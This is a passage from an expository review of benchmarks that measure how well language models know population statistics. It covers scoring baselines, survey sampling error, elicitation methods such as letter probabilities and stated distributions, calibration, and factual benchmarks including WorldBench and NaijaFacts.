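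If the true rate is exactly 50% in every subgroup, the baseline distance is zero and the score is undefined. Hu and colleagues solved the same problem by dividing each question's distance by the average even-guess distance across its dataset. An error of three points then lowers the score by the same amount on every yes-or-no question in the dataset. But they don't use an all-or-nothing baseline, so a score of 40 on *SimBench* is not equivalent to a score of 40 on the benchmark of Plečko and colleagues.

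Hu and colleagues also let scores fall below zero. Ten of the 45 models they tested had negative overall scores, including OLMo-2-7B-Instruct at −21, so an even guess was closer to the human answers than these models were. Plečko and colleagues replace every negative task score with zero, so a model with 75 on one task and −75 on another would average 37.5 instead of 0. A positive average therefore shows only that a model beat the baselines on at least one task. It can't support Plečko and colleagues' interpretation that models are closer to the truth than an even guess.

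### An example with two groups

In this example, two groups of equal size have true rates of 10% and 30% for some condition. The table gives the distance and score for the baselines and three imaginary models.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 10% | 30% | 0 | 100 |
| All-or-nothing rule | 0% | 0% | 0.40 | 0 |
| Even guess | 50% | 50% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Mean baseline | 20% | 20% | 0.20 | 50 |
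| Model A | 5% | 35% | 0.10 | 75 |
| Model B | 45% | 49% | 0.54 | 0 |
| Model C | 25% | 15% | 0.30 | 25 |

The all-or-nothing rule is off by 10 percentage points in the first group and 30 in the second. Doubling these gaps gives 0.2 and 0.6, which average 0.4. The even guess is further off, so 0.4 is the baseline distance. Model A is off by 5 points in each group, so its distance is 0.1 and its score is 1 − 0.1/0.4 = 0.75.

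Model B's figures are both below 50%, which matches the more likely answer in each group, and they rank the groups correctly. But its distance is 0.54, larger than that of the all-or-nothing rule, and it would score −35 without the floor. Model C scores higher because its percentages are closer to the true ones, even though it ranks the groups in the wrong order. Someone who only wanted to know which group to screen first would find Model B useful and Model C harmful.

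A model therefore has to know the size of the rates, not just their order, to score well. This suits the 45-year-old, who asked for a probability. For someone comparing groups, it would make sense to report a second measure for the differences between them.

The mean baseline gives every subgroup the average rate of the whole population, which is 20% here. It earns half the points in this example without any information about how the groups differ. Plečko and colleagues calculated the baseline's score but did not use it to set the zero point. On the tasks with several traits, the baseline averages 46 points, which is more than any model they tested and close to its score in this example.

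One argument for setting the zero point at the mean baseline instead is that these tasks are supposed to test whether a model knows how rates vary between subgroups, and at present someone could earn almost half the points by looking up a single national figure for each outcome. But the national figure is population knowledge too, and a score that starts from the mean baseline gives no credit for knowing it. In their May 2025 report, Plečko and colleagues suggest that a future version might move the zero point to the mean baseline. Model A would then drop from 75 points to 50, since its distance is half that of the mean baseline. *Population Fidelity* (2026) already reports accuracy relative to a similar baseline, the average of all the subgroups in a survey, with each counting equally.

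Group sizes also affect the score. If the first group made up 90% of the population, the overall rate would be 12% and the baseline distance 0.24. Model A, with the same answers as before, would fall to 58 points. The mean baseline would now predict 12% for both groups and score 70, although it would be off by 18 percentage points for the smaller one. Weighting by size is sensible for describing a whole country, but it lets a model be badly wrong about a small minority and lose few points.

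### The missing ceiling

A survey covers only some of the population, so its rates differ somewhat from the true ones by chance. A model could give the true population rates exactly and still not match the survey's. Plečko and colleagues describe a way to allow for this using the bootstrap, a standard statistical method.

The researchers draw a new sample of the same size from the survey's own respondents, with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. They recalculate the rates from the new sample and measure their distance from the original ones. They repeat this many times to see how much the results would vary by chance, then find the distance that only 5% of the new samples exceed. According to the paper's text, a model whose estimates are this far from the survey's rates scores 100, because the survey data isn't enough to tell its estimates from the true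 rates, and the score falls in a straight line from there to the baseline.

The formula printed in the paper omits this ceiling. It awards 100 points only at a distance of zero, and the version in the May 2025 report has the same omission. A formula that followed the text, with D₁₀₀ for the bootstrap distance, would be

S = 100 × (D₀ − D) / (D₀ − D₁₀₀)

with any result above 100 or below 0 moved to the nearest limit.

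The ceiling would make little difference in the largest surveys but could add a fair number of points where subgroups are small. With 500 respondents in each of the two groups above, the bootstrap distance would be about 0.05, and Model A would score about 86 instead of 75. With 50,000 in each group, it would score about 76. It is unclear from the paper alone which formula produced the published scores, but the code is public.

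Even with the ceiling, the allowance may be too small. *National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES)*, a guide from the US government's disease prevention office (ODPHP), lists clustered sampling among the survey's limitations. Interviewers visit a limited number of places, and people who live near each other tend to be alike, so a thousand respondents from those places provide less information than a thousand picked from all over the country. A bootstrap that redraws respondents one at a time doesn't account for this clustering or for any systematic error in the rates that LightGBM estimates.

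### How far to trust the true rates

Subgroups can be small even in a large national survey. *NHANES August 2021 August 2023 Response Rates*, a table from the CDC, the US public health agency, shows that of 693 people aged 80 and over identified for the survey, 292 were interviewed and 180 were examined. If a quarter of those 180 had diabetes, the margin of error would be about six percentage points in either direction, before accounting for clustering.

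The same row shows how many people are missing. Only 65.6% of households completed the short initial screening interview. The agency multiplies its later response rates by this figure, which brings them to 27.6% for the interview and 17.0% for the examination. Older people are an extreme case, but response rates have fallen in general. CDC's *National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES)* reports that 86% of eligible people gave an interview in NHANES III, a six-year round that ended in 1994, compared with 52% in 2017–2018.

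Statisticians adjust the sample weights to make up for people missing from the survey, so that the weighted sample matches the population on traits such as age and sex. This works if the people who decline are similar to participants of the same age and sex. If they are sicker, the survey will underestimate disease, and drawing more bootstrap samples won't reveal the error.

Self-reports also miss what respondents don't know or won't admit. *Prevalence of Total, Diagnosed, and Undiagnosed Diabetes in Adults* (2024), a brief from the US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), counts people as having diagnosed diabetes if they say a doctor or other health professional has ever told them they had it, other than during pregnancy. The brief gives separate figures for undiagnosed cases. A telephone survey such as BRFSS, the source of all 13 diabetes tasks with several traits, can't detect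 those cases.

Suppose 12% of every subgroup reports a diabetes diagnosis and another 4% has the disease without knowing it. A model that answers 16% gives the true prevalence but scores only 67 against the survey's 12%. People may also hide drug use from interviewers. The score is so strict for rare outcomes that an accurate model could lose most of its points because of a little concealment.

These errors are too small to explain a model's estimate of 45% for a rate of 10%. They matter more when two models' scores are a few points apart, or when a model scores near the top of the scale and the remaining gap may come from error in the survey rather than in the model's answers.

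A model's answer can also differ from the benchmark's because it describes a different year. Models learn from text written over decades, while the dated sources in the benchmark describe 2021 to 2023, and the marijuana question doesn't mention a year. If a model gave the share of women among computer science graduates as 17.6%, which was correct for 2010–11, it would score 80 on that degree alone against the 2020–21 figure of 21.9%. Surveys also change their methods. CDC's *Overview of Post–COVID-19 Pandemic Sample (NHANES August 2021–August 2023)* explains that when NHANES resumed after the pandemic, its organisers redesigned the sampling to reduce personal contact with interviewers. Part of the difference between an older figure and a newer one may therefore come from a change in method.

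The crime tasks have a more basic problem. Plečko and colleagues describe the FBI data as arrest statistics but say they use them to investigate crime rates. Arrests depend on which crimes people report, where police patrol and which suspects they catch. If two groups committed an offence equally often but police arrested members of one group twice as often, the arrests would split 67% to 33%. A model that answered 50% for each group would be right about who committed the offence but would score 0, because its answer matches the even-guess baseline. These tasks can show whether a model knows the arrest figures if the question mentions arrests.

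All ten sources describe the United States, as Plečko and colleagues acknowledge, so a good score isn't evidence that a model knows the rates of diabetes or home ownership in other countries. *SimBench* draws on participants from more than 130 countries, but its questions mostly concern opinions, choices and judgements. The marijuana question in Plečko and colleagues' benchmark doesn't name a country, so a model that gave an accurate worldwide rate for 16-year-olds would lose points for any difference from the American figure.

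## Reading a distribution out of a model

A population benchmark compares the survey's rates with the model's own distribution. Testers have to obtain that distribution by questioning the model and converting its responses into percentages, a procedure researchers call elicitation. The choice of procedure can determine whether a model looks ignorant of a population or fairly well informed about it.

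### Four procedures

A language model writes one small piece of text, or token, at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Testers can use these next-token probabilities by asking a multiple-choice question and reading off the probability of each answer letter. Plečko and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Has a person aged 16 years ever used marijuana?" and the options "A. yes" and "B. no". If the model gives the letter A a probability of 0.01 and the letter B a probability of 0.03, they divide the first number by the sum of the two:

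P(yes) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03) = 0.25

This step, called renormalisation, makes the answers add up to 100%. In this invented example, the 25% describes only the 4% of replies that would begin with A or B. The other 96% might begin with "Yes" or "It depends", and they could favour a different answer. A tester who reports the total probability of the answer letters as well as the ratio lets readers see how much of the model's behaviour the result covers.

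Models also tend to favour certain letters or positions, whatever the answers are. Plečko and colleagues therefore ask each question with the answers in every possible order and average the results. If "yes" gets 25% as option A and 45% as option B, they record 35%. Five answers have 120 possible orders, and for longer lists they use 120 random orders.

A tester who can't see the next-token probabilities can ask the same question many times and count the answers. This also works for models that write out their reasoning first, where the probability of the final letter depends on the reasoning they happened to write. But a precise estimate takes many calls. Plečko and colleagues decided against repeated sampling for two closed OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, because even 100 repeats leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way for a rate near 50%. The tasks for these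 models needed up to 250 questions each, so 100 repeats would have meant up to 25,000 calls for one task. Reducing the margin to one point would take nearly 10,000 repeats per question.

Asking a model for the percentage directly takes one call. Plečko and colleagues offer 22 options, ordered from 0% through five-point intervals to 100%, and use the midpoint of whichever interval the model ranks highest. The lowest interval counts as 2.5%, so 0% is the closest option for any subgroup with a true rate below 1.25%. Their all-or-nothing baseline also predicts 0% for these subgroups. They don't vary the order of the options, so a preference for the letter A would look like a preference for 0%. Other teams avoid lettered options by having the model write a number, or a full list of answers with a percentage for each.

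The remaining procedure is to have the model play a person. The tester describes someone, such as a 45-year-old woman who doesn't smoke, and tells the model to answer a survey question as she would. After doing this for many people, the tester counts the answers. The count can be wrong even if the model has the right rate, because the model may always give the more likely answer. A condition that affects 24% of the people described would then not appear in the count.

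### Confidence and frequency

A probability of 70% from a model can be a confidence or a frequency. If a model gives London a 70% chance of being the capital of England, the number is the model's confidence, and it should approach 100% as the model learns more. If a model estimates that 70% of households in a town own their home, the number is a frequency. That estimate may already be exactly right, and moving it towards 100% would then make it worse.

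*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) makes the same distinction. If each question has one correct answer, a model's uncertainty shows only what it doesn't know. But some questions don't contain enough information to determine the outcome, such as predicting a person's income from their age and job. For those questions, having the right amount of uncertainty is a form of knowledge about the population.

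Testers usually check confidence by measuring calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often its answers are right. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses nearly 49,000 true or false statements in eight languages. If a calibrated model gives a probability of 70% to each of a large number of such statements, about 70% of them are true. A single statement can't show whether the model is calibrated, because it is either true or false. In a population test, however, testers can score a single answer, because the survey supplies a percentage to compare it with.

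Cruz and colleagues apply calibration to people. They sort survey respondents into bins according to the probability the model gave them, and calculate

ECE = Σ(m) (n(m) / n) · | y(m) − r(m) |

where n(m) is the number of the n respondents who fall in bin m, y(m) is the share of them who have the outcome, and r(m) is the average probability the model gave them. ECE stands for expected calibration error, and lower is better.

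The table shows this measure and Plečko and colleagues' score for the same answers. It uses the earlier example of two groups of equal size, with true rates of 10% and 30%.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Calibration error | Population score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean baseline | 20% | 20% | 0 | 50 |
| Model A | 5% | 35% | 0.05 | 75 |
| All-or-nothing rule | 0% | 0% | 0.20 | 0 |

The mean baseline is perfectly calibrated because it gives everyone 20%, and 20% of people have the condition. Model A has a small calibration error but a better population score, because it captures most of the difference between the groups. A calibration test pools the people who received the same number, so it can't detect a model's failure to distinguish between those people. When each group's number falls in its own bin, as with Model A, the calibration error is exactly half the distance that Plečko and colleagues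 measure, and the two tests agree.

Using a factual test for a population question, or the reverse, does more damage. Suppose a tester treats the sex of a computer science graduate as a fact and enters "male" as the correct answer. A model that gives "male" 78% would then look underconfident, because its answer would be marked right every time. A developer who corrected this would push the model towards 100% and lose an accurate estimate. Conversely, a population test would put 70% for London at a distance of 0.6 from the truth, even if the model's confidence is accurate because it is right in 70% of such cases.

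### Whether the marijuana question asks for a frequency

The question "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" is ambiguous because it doesn't mention a share, a survey or any particular person. It could mean "Has any 16-year-old ever used marijuana?", and the answer is certainly yes. It could also be a request to guess about one unknown 16-year-old, in which case the best guess is "no" if fewer than half have tried it. Or it could be an interviewer's question that the model should answer in character. Even a model that had learned the exact rate might put nearly all its probability on "yes" under the first interpretation and on "no" under the second, and both results would match the survey badly.

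One argument for reading a frequency from the letters assumes a model trained only to predict text, with enough representative interviews in its training data. Such a model would give "yes" a probability close to the share of respondents who said it. But actual training text isn't a representative sample of interviews, and developers train most models further to give the best answer to a question rather than to reproduce the mix of answers people give.

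The direct version, "What is the probability that a person aged 16 years ever used marijuana?", is much closer to a request for a frequency, though it still leaves out the country and the year. Cruz and colleagues include both by stating in their prompt that the data describe a respondent to a survey of US residents in 2018.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, removed nearly all the ambiguity. They tested Jev, a commercial model from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability for each answer option. In each prompt, they named the survey, said that a respondent was drawn from it at random, and asked which answer that respondent gave. Jev estimated that 32% of respondents had medical debt, close to the survey's 30%. But it estimated that 70% had a retirement account, when the survey found 56%, and that 57% considered men and women similar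 as parents, when the survey found 34%. Ambiguous wording can explain some poor results on population questions, but clear wording doesn't guarantee an accurate answer.

### How order and training affect the answer letters

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, showed that the probabilities a model gives to answer letters can have little to do with the question. They gave 25 questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3. The US population splits almost evenly on the question about sex, while nearly everyone answers "no" when asked about giving birth in the past year. A typical model without instruction training spread its probability across the answers about equally widely for both questions. All the models substantially favoured or avoided the letter A, and the smaller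 ones often chose it almost regardless of the answer it stood for.

Averaging over answer orders removes this bias but may leave only an even split between the options. A model that always assigns the letter A 90% will assign "yes" 90% in one order and 10% in the other, for an average of 50%. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, behaved roughly this way. After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over the orders, these models' answers were close to an even split on every question. Instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to follow instructions, varied more from question to question. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. However, the standard prompt contained just the question and the options, so nothing in it indicated that the answers should describe the United States.

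Cruz and colleagues specified the population and still found large errors. They gave 17 models ten facts about each of 160,000 census respondents and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. Base models mostly gave probabilities near 50%, while their instruction-tuned versions often gave probabilities near 0% or 100%, even when the researchers supplied too few facts to determine the answer. When Mixtral 8x7B received two to ten facts per person, the standard deviation of its probabilities was at most 0.06 for the base model and at least 0.16 for the tuned version.

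These two habits resemble the two baselines that define a score of zero for Plečko and colleagues. A model that stays near 50% behaves like the even guess, and one that goes to the extremes behaves like the all-or-nothing rule. The letters could therefore produce a poor score for either version of a model, whatever rate it would give if asked directly. This may partly explain why Plečko and colleagues found that instruction tuning made little overall difference to the models' scores.

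When Cruz and colleagues asked for a number instead of a letter, the calibration error of GPT-4o mini fell from 0.24 to 0.05, and that of the tuned Mixtral 8x22B from 0.21 to 0.11. The tuned Llama 3 70B improved only from 0.27 to 0.25, and the tuned Yi 34B got slightly worse. The numbers were slightly less useful for ranking people. GPT-4o mini gave a randomly chosen high earner a higher probability than a randomly chosen low earner 85% of the time with letters and 83% with numbers. It is therefore better to ask for a number when the rate itself is needed, though letters might be reasonable for someone who only needs to rank people by their chance of earning a high income.

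### Describing a population and simulating it

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared three procedures on opinions instead of incomes. The models had to reproduce how groups such as Republicans, women or the people of a given country had answered survey questions, or how willing they were to read certain books. The procedures were to have the model state the percentages, to have it write a sequence of 30 answers as if 30 people had replied, and to read its next-token probabilities for the answer letters. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers. This distance is half the one Plečko and colleagues use, and a guess that spreads probability evenly over the answers has a distance of 0.363.

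| | Stated percentages | 30 answers | Letter probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not tested |

All four models beat the even guess when they state percentages, but the three with letter probabilities do worse than the even guess when those probabilities are used. Of those three, GPT-4 has the best result with one procedure and the worst with another. Meister and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns a knowledge-to-simulation gap. Part of that gap comes from using only 30 answers, since 30 draws from the true distribution would be at an average distance of 0.115 from it. Rescaling GPT-4's letter probabilities to make them less extreme reduced their distance to 0.273, so they did contain information about the groups, but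 the same correction hardly helped Llama 3 70B.

Later work found a more severe version of the problem in repeated sampling. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls, and when they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls.

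Raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's choices more varied, couldn't fix this. The model's probabilities favoured A over B by more than a million to one. Bringing that down to 70 to 30 would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows a maximum of 2. GPT-4o did well when Jang and colleagues asked for a list of 20 answers in a single reply, probably because it could take account of the answers it had already written. It could also state the target percentages accurately, but it only had to copy them from the prompt.

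Their survey test is better evidence about knowledge, because the prompts didn't contain the results. On 100 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, GPT-4o's stated distributions were an average distance of 0.22 from the real ones. When it played 100 described people per question, the distance was 0.46. Choosing the descriptions to match the actual respondents didn't help. In a repeat test, 57% of person-question pairs produced the same answer in all 50 calls. Each description covered only six traits, such as age, education and party, so it fit many people who wouldn't all give the same answer, even if each of them might repeat their own answer fifty times.

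Answer order still affected GPT-4o's responses. Jang and colleagues made use of this by varying the order and wording from one described person to the next, which reduced the distance from the survey from 0.46 to 0.36. The stated distribution was still much closer to the survey.

Instruction tuning seems to be a large part of the cause. The developers of the OLMo-2 family released a version from each stage of training, and the average distance from a requested distribution rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.442 after the last stage. Jang and colleagues suggest that rewarding a single best answer during training teaches models to repeat it. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reports that further training can also help. On opinion questions, a model trained to draw answers in the proportions given in the prompt did so more accurately than the best prompting method.

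Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, found that base models are better than their tuned versions at simulating people, while the tuned versions are generally better at stating a distribution. They used 59 economic questions from Pew and had models either state a distribution or answer in their own words as members of a group. Another model sorted those answers into categories. When stating distributions, the tuned Qwen3-14B had a distance of 0.213 from the real distribution, compared with 0.236 for its base version. When simulating people, the distances were 0.458 for the tuned version and 0.263 for the base. Differences between the base models' simulated groups were about 70% as large as the real ones, while those between the tuned models' groups were about twice as large. Claude Opus 4.6, which only stated distributions, had the lowest distance at 0.142. Nobody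 outside the companies can run the same comparison on the strongest models, because their developers don't release the base versions.

Models trained specifically to imitate human behaviour tend to do better when they simulate a population than when they describe it. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models were more accurate when they described the population's distribution than when researchers sampled their answers, but Centaur-70B ranked second when sampled and last when it described the distribution.

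A stated distribution is thus usually the best evidence of what a general-purpose chat model has learned about a population, and letter probabilities alone are poor grounds for concluding that it has learned nothing. The models tested by Plečko and colleagues also scored higher when asked for a probability. But a good stated distribution doesn't show how the model will behave. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B gave only two different places when asked for a travel destination 300 times, but listed 35 when asked once for a distribution. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) points out that the most likely answer in a stated distribution may not be the one the model gives when asked the question directly. Anyone studying what users will read should therefore look at the model's answers.

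### Whether stated probabilities match decisions

A percentage stated by a model might have no connection to anything else the model does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical cases in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same evidence and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

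Their main test checks whether the decision reflects information that is missing from the stated probability. Suppose a model gives many patients a 30% probability of being ill but diagnoses only some of them. If the patients it diagnoses are ill more often than the others, the model must have used information about them that the 30% left out. The test doesn't require the 30% to be accurate, since a model could act consistently on a wrong number. It also doesn't require assuming how bad a missed diagnosis is compared with a false alarm.

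Yamin and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two settings of GPT-5 on four sets of cases, covering heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. In all 16 combinations of model and condition, the stated probability lacked some information that the decision contained, though usually not much for the stronger models. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The decisions mostly moved in the expected direction as the stated probability rose, and the one clear exception was Llama 4 Scout on childhood fever.

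These models' stated probabilities are therefore a fair but incomplete summary of what guides their decisions. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a model that misreported its probabilities skilfully enough could still pass the test. The cases also concern individual patients, and a model might use a percentage for a whole population differently.

### Whether the answers fit one joint distribution

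Percentages about the same population also have to agree with each other. In the invented town described earlier, 60% of adults are under 45, and 4% of that group have diabetes. The other 40% are 45 or over, and 24% of that group have it. The overall rate must be 0.60 × 0.04 + 0.40 × 0.24 = 0.12, or 12%. If a model gives the first four figures and then an overall rate of 20%, no town could have all five.

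Yamin and colleagues ran this check on their medical cases by asking models for the overall probability and for the pieces that should add up to it. The gap between the overall probability and the sum of the pieces was usually much larger for the models than for a simple statistical program trained on the real data. No model was consistently the best, and models whose decisions matched their stated probabilities didn't necessarily give probabilities that added up.

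Wu and Xiao applied a stricter check to Jev. The share of people with two traits has to be the same whichever trait is considered first. In the town, 40% of people are older adults and 24% of those have diabetes, while 12% of people have diabetes and 80% of those are older adults, so both calculations give 9.6% of everyone. Wu and Xiao built simulated populations in this way from Jev's conditional probabilities, starting with a known answer to one survey question and adding two more answers in both possible orders.

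The two orders produced different populations. For three questions about race relations, 11.9% of the simulated people would have to change their answers for one population to match the other. For three questions about investments, credit-card debt and car loans, the figure was 8.8%. Since the two populations for the race-relations questions are 11.9% apart, at least one of them must be about 6% or more away from the true one. A tester can therefore detect this kind of error without survey data.

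A model can give the same results in either order and still be wrong. When Wu and Xiao predicted the second and third answers separately, which makes the order irrelevant, the simulated population was still 23% away from the survey's on the race questions. Accurate rates for single answers don't guarantee an accurate rate for the combination either. The survey's separate rates for credit-card debt and car loans are consistent with anywhere from 0% to about 41% of people having both. In the survey, 28% had both, compared with 16% in the simulation that added credit-card debt first.

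This evidence covers one version of one commercial model and a few yes-or-no questions that the researchers chose, so it can't show how common such contradictions are. It still matters for questions like the one from the tired 45-year-old, who gave four traits. A model could give her a plausible percentage, then give figures for her age group, weight and smoking that no single population could produce.

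## When a statistic is asked as a fact

Many tests use quiz questions about populations. The model may have to give a published figure, such as Nigeria's fertility rate, identify the group with the highest rate of something, or determine whether a group's share passes a threshold. Each question has one correct answer, so a grader can mark the response right or wrong even though the question concerns a population. A good score reveals more about population knowledge when the answers contain more information about the distribution.

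### What a figure, a ranking and a threshold keep

| Form | What a right answer shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published figure | One share or average | The spread around an average, and the rates in subgroups |
| Ranking | Which group is highest or lowest | All the rates and the gaps between them |
| Threshold | Which side of a line a rate is on | How far it is from the line |

For a yes-or-no trait, one percentage gives the whole marginal distribution, but an average doesn't show how values are spread around it. The total fertility rate, for example, is the average number of children women would have if they lived through their childbearing years at current birth rates. A rate of five fits a country where nearly every woman has four to six children, and also one where half have two and half have eight.

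A question can also ask for a ranking instead of numbers. *Fact-or-Fair* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which tests fairness as well as knowledge, uses 19 US statistics, including unemployment, home ownership and diabetes. Its prompt defines the statistic and asks which of two sexes, or which of four racial and ethnic groups, has the highest or lowest value. Correctly naming both the highest and the lowest of four groups leaves only two of the 24 possible rankings. But the correct answer is the same whether the top group leads by 0.1 percentage points or by 40. In the earlier example with two groups, one model ranked them correctly but gave percentages so inaccurate that it scored zero.

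When groups have similar figures, their correct ranking can also depend on how the figures are calculated. Huang and colleagues calculated obesity rates by averaging state rates. Such an average gives Wyoming as much influence as California unless it is weighted by population.

Wang and colleagues use thresholds in their questions. One asks whether White workers, Black workers or neither group was overrepresented among social and human service assistants in 2020 "by more than 10%" relative to its share of the workforce. If a group makes up 12% of all workers and 13.4% of an occupation, it counts as overrepresented because the threshold is 13.2%. A model that estimates the group's share of the occupation at 13.0% will answer "neither" and be wrong, while a model that estimates it at 40% will be right. If a reader takes "10%" to mean ten percentage points, the threshold rises to 22%, which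 makes the first model right and the second wrong.

The "neither" option tests whether a model recognises that two groups are about equal, which a plain ranking can't do. Wang and colleagues include 1,000 questions where the groups differ and 1,000 where they don't. A model that always answered "neither" would get half of them right, so they separately report how often a model finds the differences that exist, a measure on which that model would score zero.

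### How graders treat a near miss

A question can ask for a published statistic as a number, but the grader may still ignore how close a wrong answer was. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested models on 14,782 questions about 526 US counties. Most of the questions came from local news and Reddit discussions. The other 6,120 cover 34 official measures in 180 counties. Half of these ask for a number, and the rest compare two counties. A numerical answer is correct only if it is within 2% of the true value. If 5% of a county's workers commute by public transport, the answer has to be between 4.9% and 5.1%.

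GPT-4.1 with web search scored highest on the numerical questions, at 15.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest without search, at 12.8%. On the other questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro with search reached 56.8%. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 without search both scored 6.2% on the numerical questions, although GPT-4o answered only 40% of the questions and GPT-4.1 answered all of them. In *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?*, a follow-up with over 12,000 questions, Gao and Thebault-Spieker (2026) again found models weak on census figures.

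These scores don't show whether the wrong answers were close. They also mix population rates with other local facts, such as the number of public libraries and the share of cropland that farmers fertilise.

Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, measured the size of the error instead. For a true value a and a model's answer b, the error is

E = |a − b| / max(a, b)

An answer that is double or half the true value has an error of 0.5, and the error never exceeds 1. The table applies the three methods to a yes-or-no trait with a true rate of 30% in a single group. The population score is the one Plečko and colleagues use, without the allowance for sampling error. The nearest baseline is an even guess between yes and no.

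| Model's answer | Within 2% of the true value? | Relative error | Population score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.4% | Right | 0.01 | 98 |
| 33% | Wrong | 0.09 | 85 |
| 45% | Wrong | 0.33 | 25 |
| 90% | Wrong | 0.67 | 0 |

An answer of 33% would be good enough for most purposes. Under the 2% rule it gets the same mark as an answer of 90%, but it loses only 15 points when the score depends on distance from the correct figure.

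Relative error has its own weakness, which is that it depends on which part of the distribution the question is about. Suppose women hold 10% of the seats in a parliament and a model answers 5%. The relative error is 0.5. If the question had been about men, the equivalent answer would have been 95% against a true value of 90%, a relative error of about 0.06. The distance that Plečko and colleagues use is 0.1 in both cases.

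*WorldBench* covers 11 World Bank statistics, such as unemployment, maternal mortality and access to electricity, for about 200 countries each. It tested 20 models from 2023, so the error rates are mainly of historical interest. The best model had an average error of 0.19, and most were near 0.4. Averaged over all the models, the error was 0.32 for North America and 0.46 for sub-Saharan Africa, and it rose steadily from high-income to low-income countries.

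Some models added a source to their answers, but this did not indicate accuracy. In 650 replies that mentioned the World Bank, the average error against the World Bank's own data was 0.465.

The reference figures were also somewhat uncertain. Moayeri and colleagues averaged the latest three years of data for each country, but the answers from 13 of the 20 models were closest to the figures for 2021 alone. They don't expect any model to reach zero error, because some statistics change noticeably from year to year and organisations measure them differently.

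### NaijaFacts

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models lack a country's statistics or merely handle its languages badly. Speakers of Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin wrote 100 questions, mostly on population and health, and translated them into English. The team then adapted the questions to the United Kingdom and the United States. Each model had to answer 1,500 questions from memory, 100 for each combination of three countries and five languages.

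The eight models were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3 235B, Mistral Large 3 and two small models adapted to African languages, N-ATLaS and AfroLlama-V1. Claude Opus 5 also marked the replies. Its instructions were to accept differences of wording and rounding, such as 89% for 88.9%. Nobody checked its marks against those of people or another model, which is a weakness, especially because it marked its own answers.

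The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across the eight models.

| Country in the question | English | Nigerian Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15.1 | 13.2 | 11.2 |
| UK | 49.2 | 44.9 | 35.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 |
| US | 50.2 | 44.2 | 35.1 | 33.5 | 26.6 |

In English, scores were about 30 points lower on questions about Nigeria than on questions about the US or the UK. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered scores by 9 points on the Nigerian questions and by 22 to 24 points on the US and UK questions. Asking for answers in English while keeping the questions in the Nigerian languages changed the averages by less than two points. The models therefore seem to lack most of the Nigerian figures, rather than having them but being unable to express them.

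The strongest models had the same problem. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6 scored 66% to 79% on the UK and US questions in English, but only 28% or 29% on the Nigerian ones. No model exceeded 31% on Nigeria in any language. The two small adapted models scored 15% and 11% in English, so training on Nigerian or other African languages had not made them accurate on these statistics.

Some of the gap between countries may come from how the team built the test. The Nigerian authors supplied the Nigerian answers from official statistics. For the other two countries, an AI research assistant looked up the figures and the same authors checked them, which may have favoured figures that are easy to find online. Eight UK answers and nine US answers come from a database on water and sanitation, and a model could guess some of them because rates of access in rich countries are often close to 100%.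 Even if models got all of these right and none of their Nigerian counterparts right, that would explain less than a third of the 30-point gap.

A more serious limit is that 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from one report, the 2024 Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey. A model that had learned its tables could answer most of the set, so the test contains far fewer independent facts than questions. The report came out in 2025, so some models may never have seen it. Afolabi and colleagues argue that this does not explain the low scores, because models did little better on figures from the 2006 census (9.2% correct, compared with 8.6% for the survey), but only three questions draw on that census.

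Some questions test knowledge of how Nigeria collects its statistics, which someone could have without knowing the figures. One asks what NPC stands for (the National Population Commission), and another asks for the age range of the women interviewed in the survey. Models averaged 59.8% on the 11 questions about the statistical system.

### From Nigeria to 54 countries

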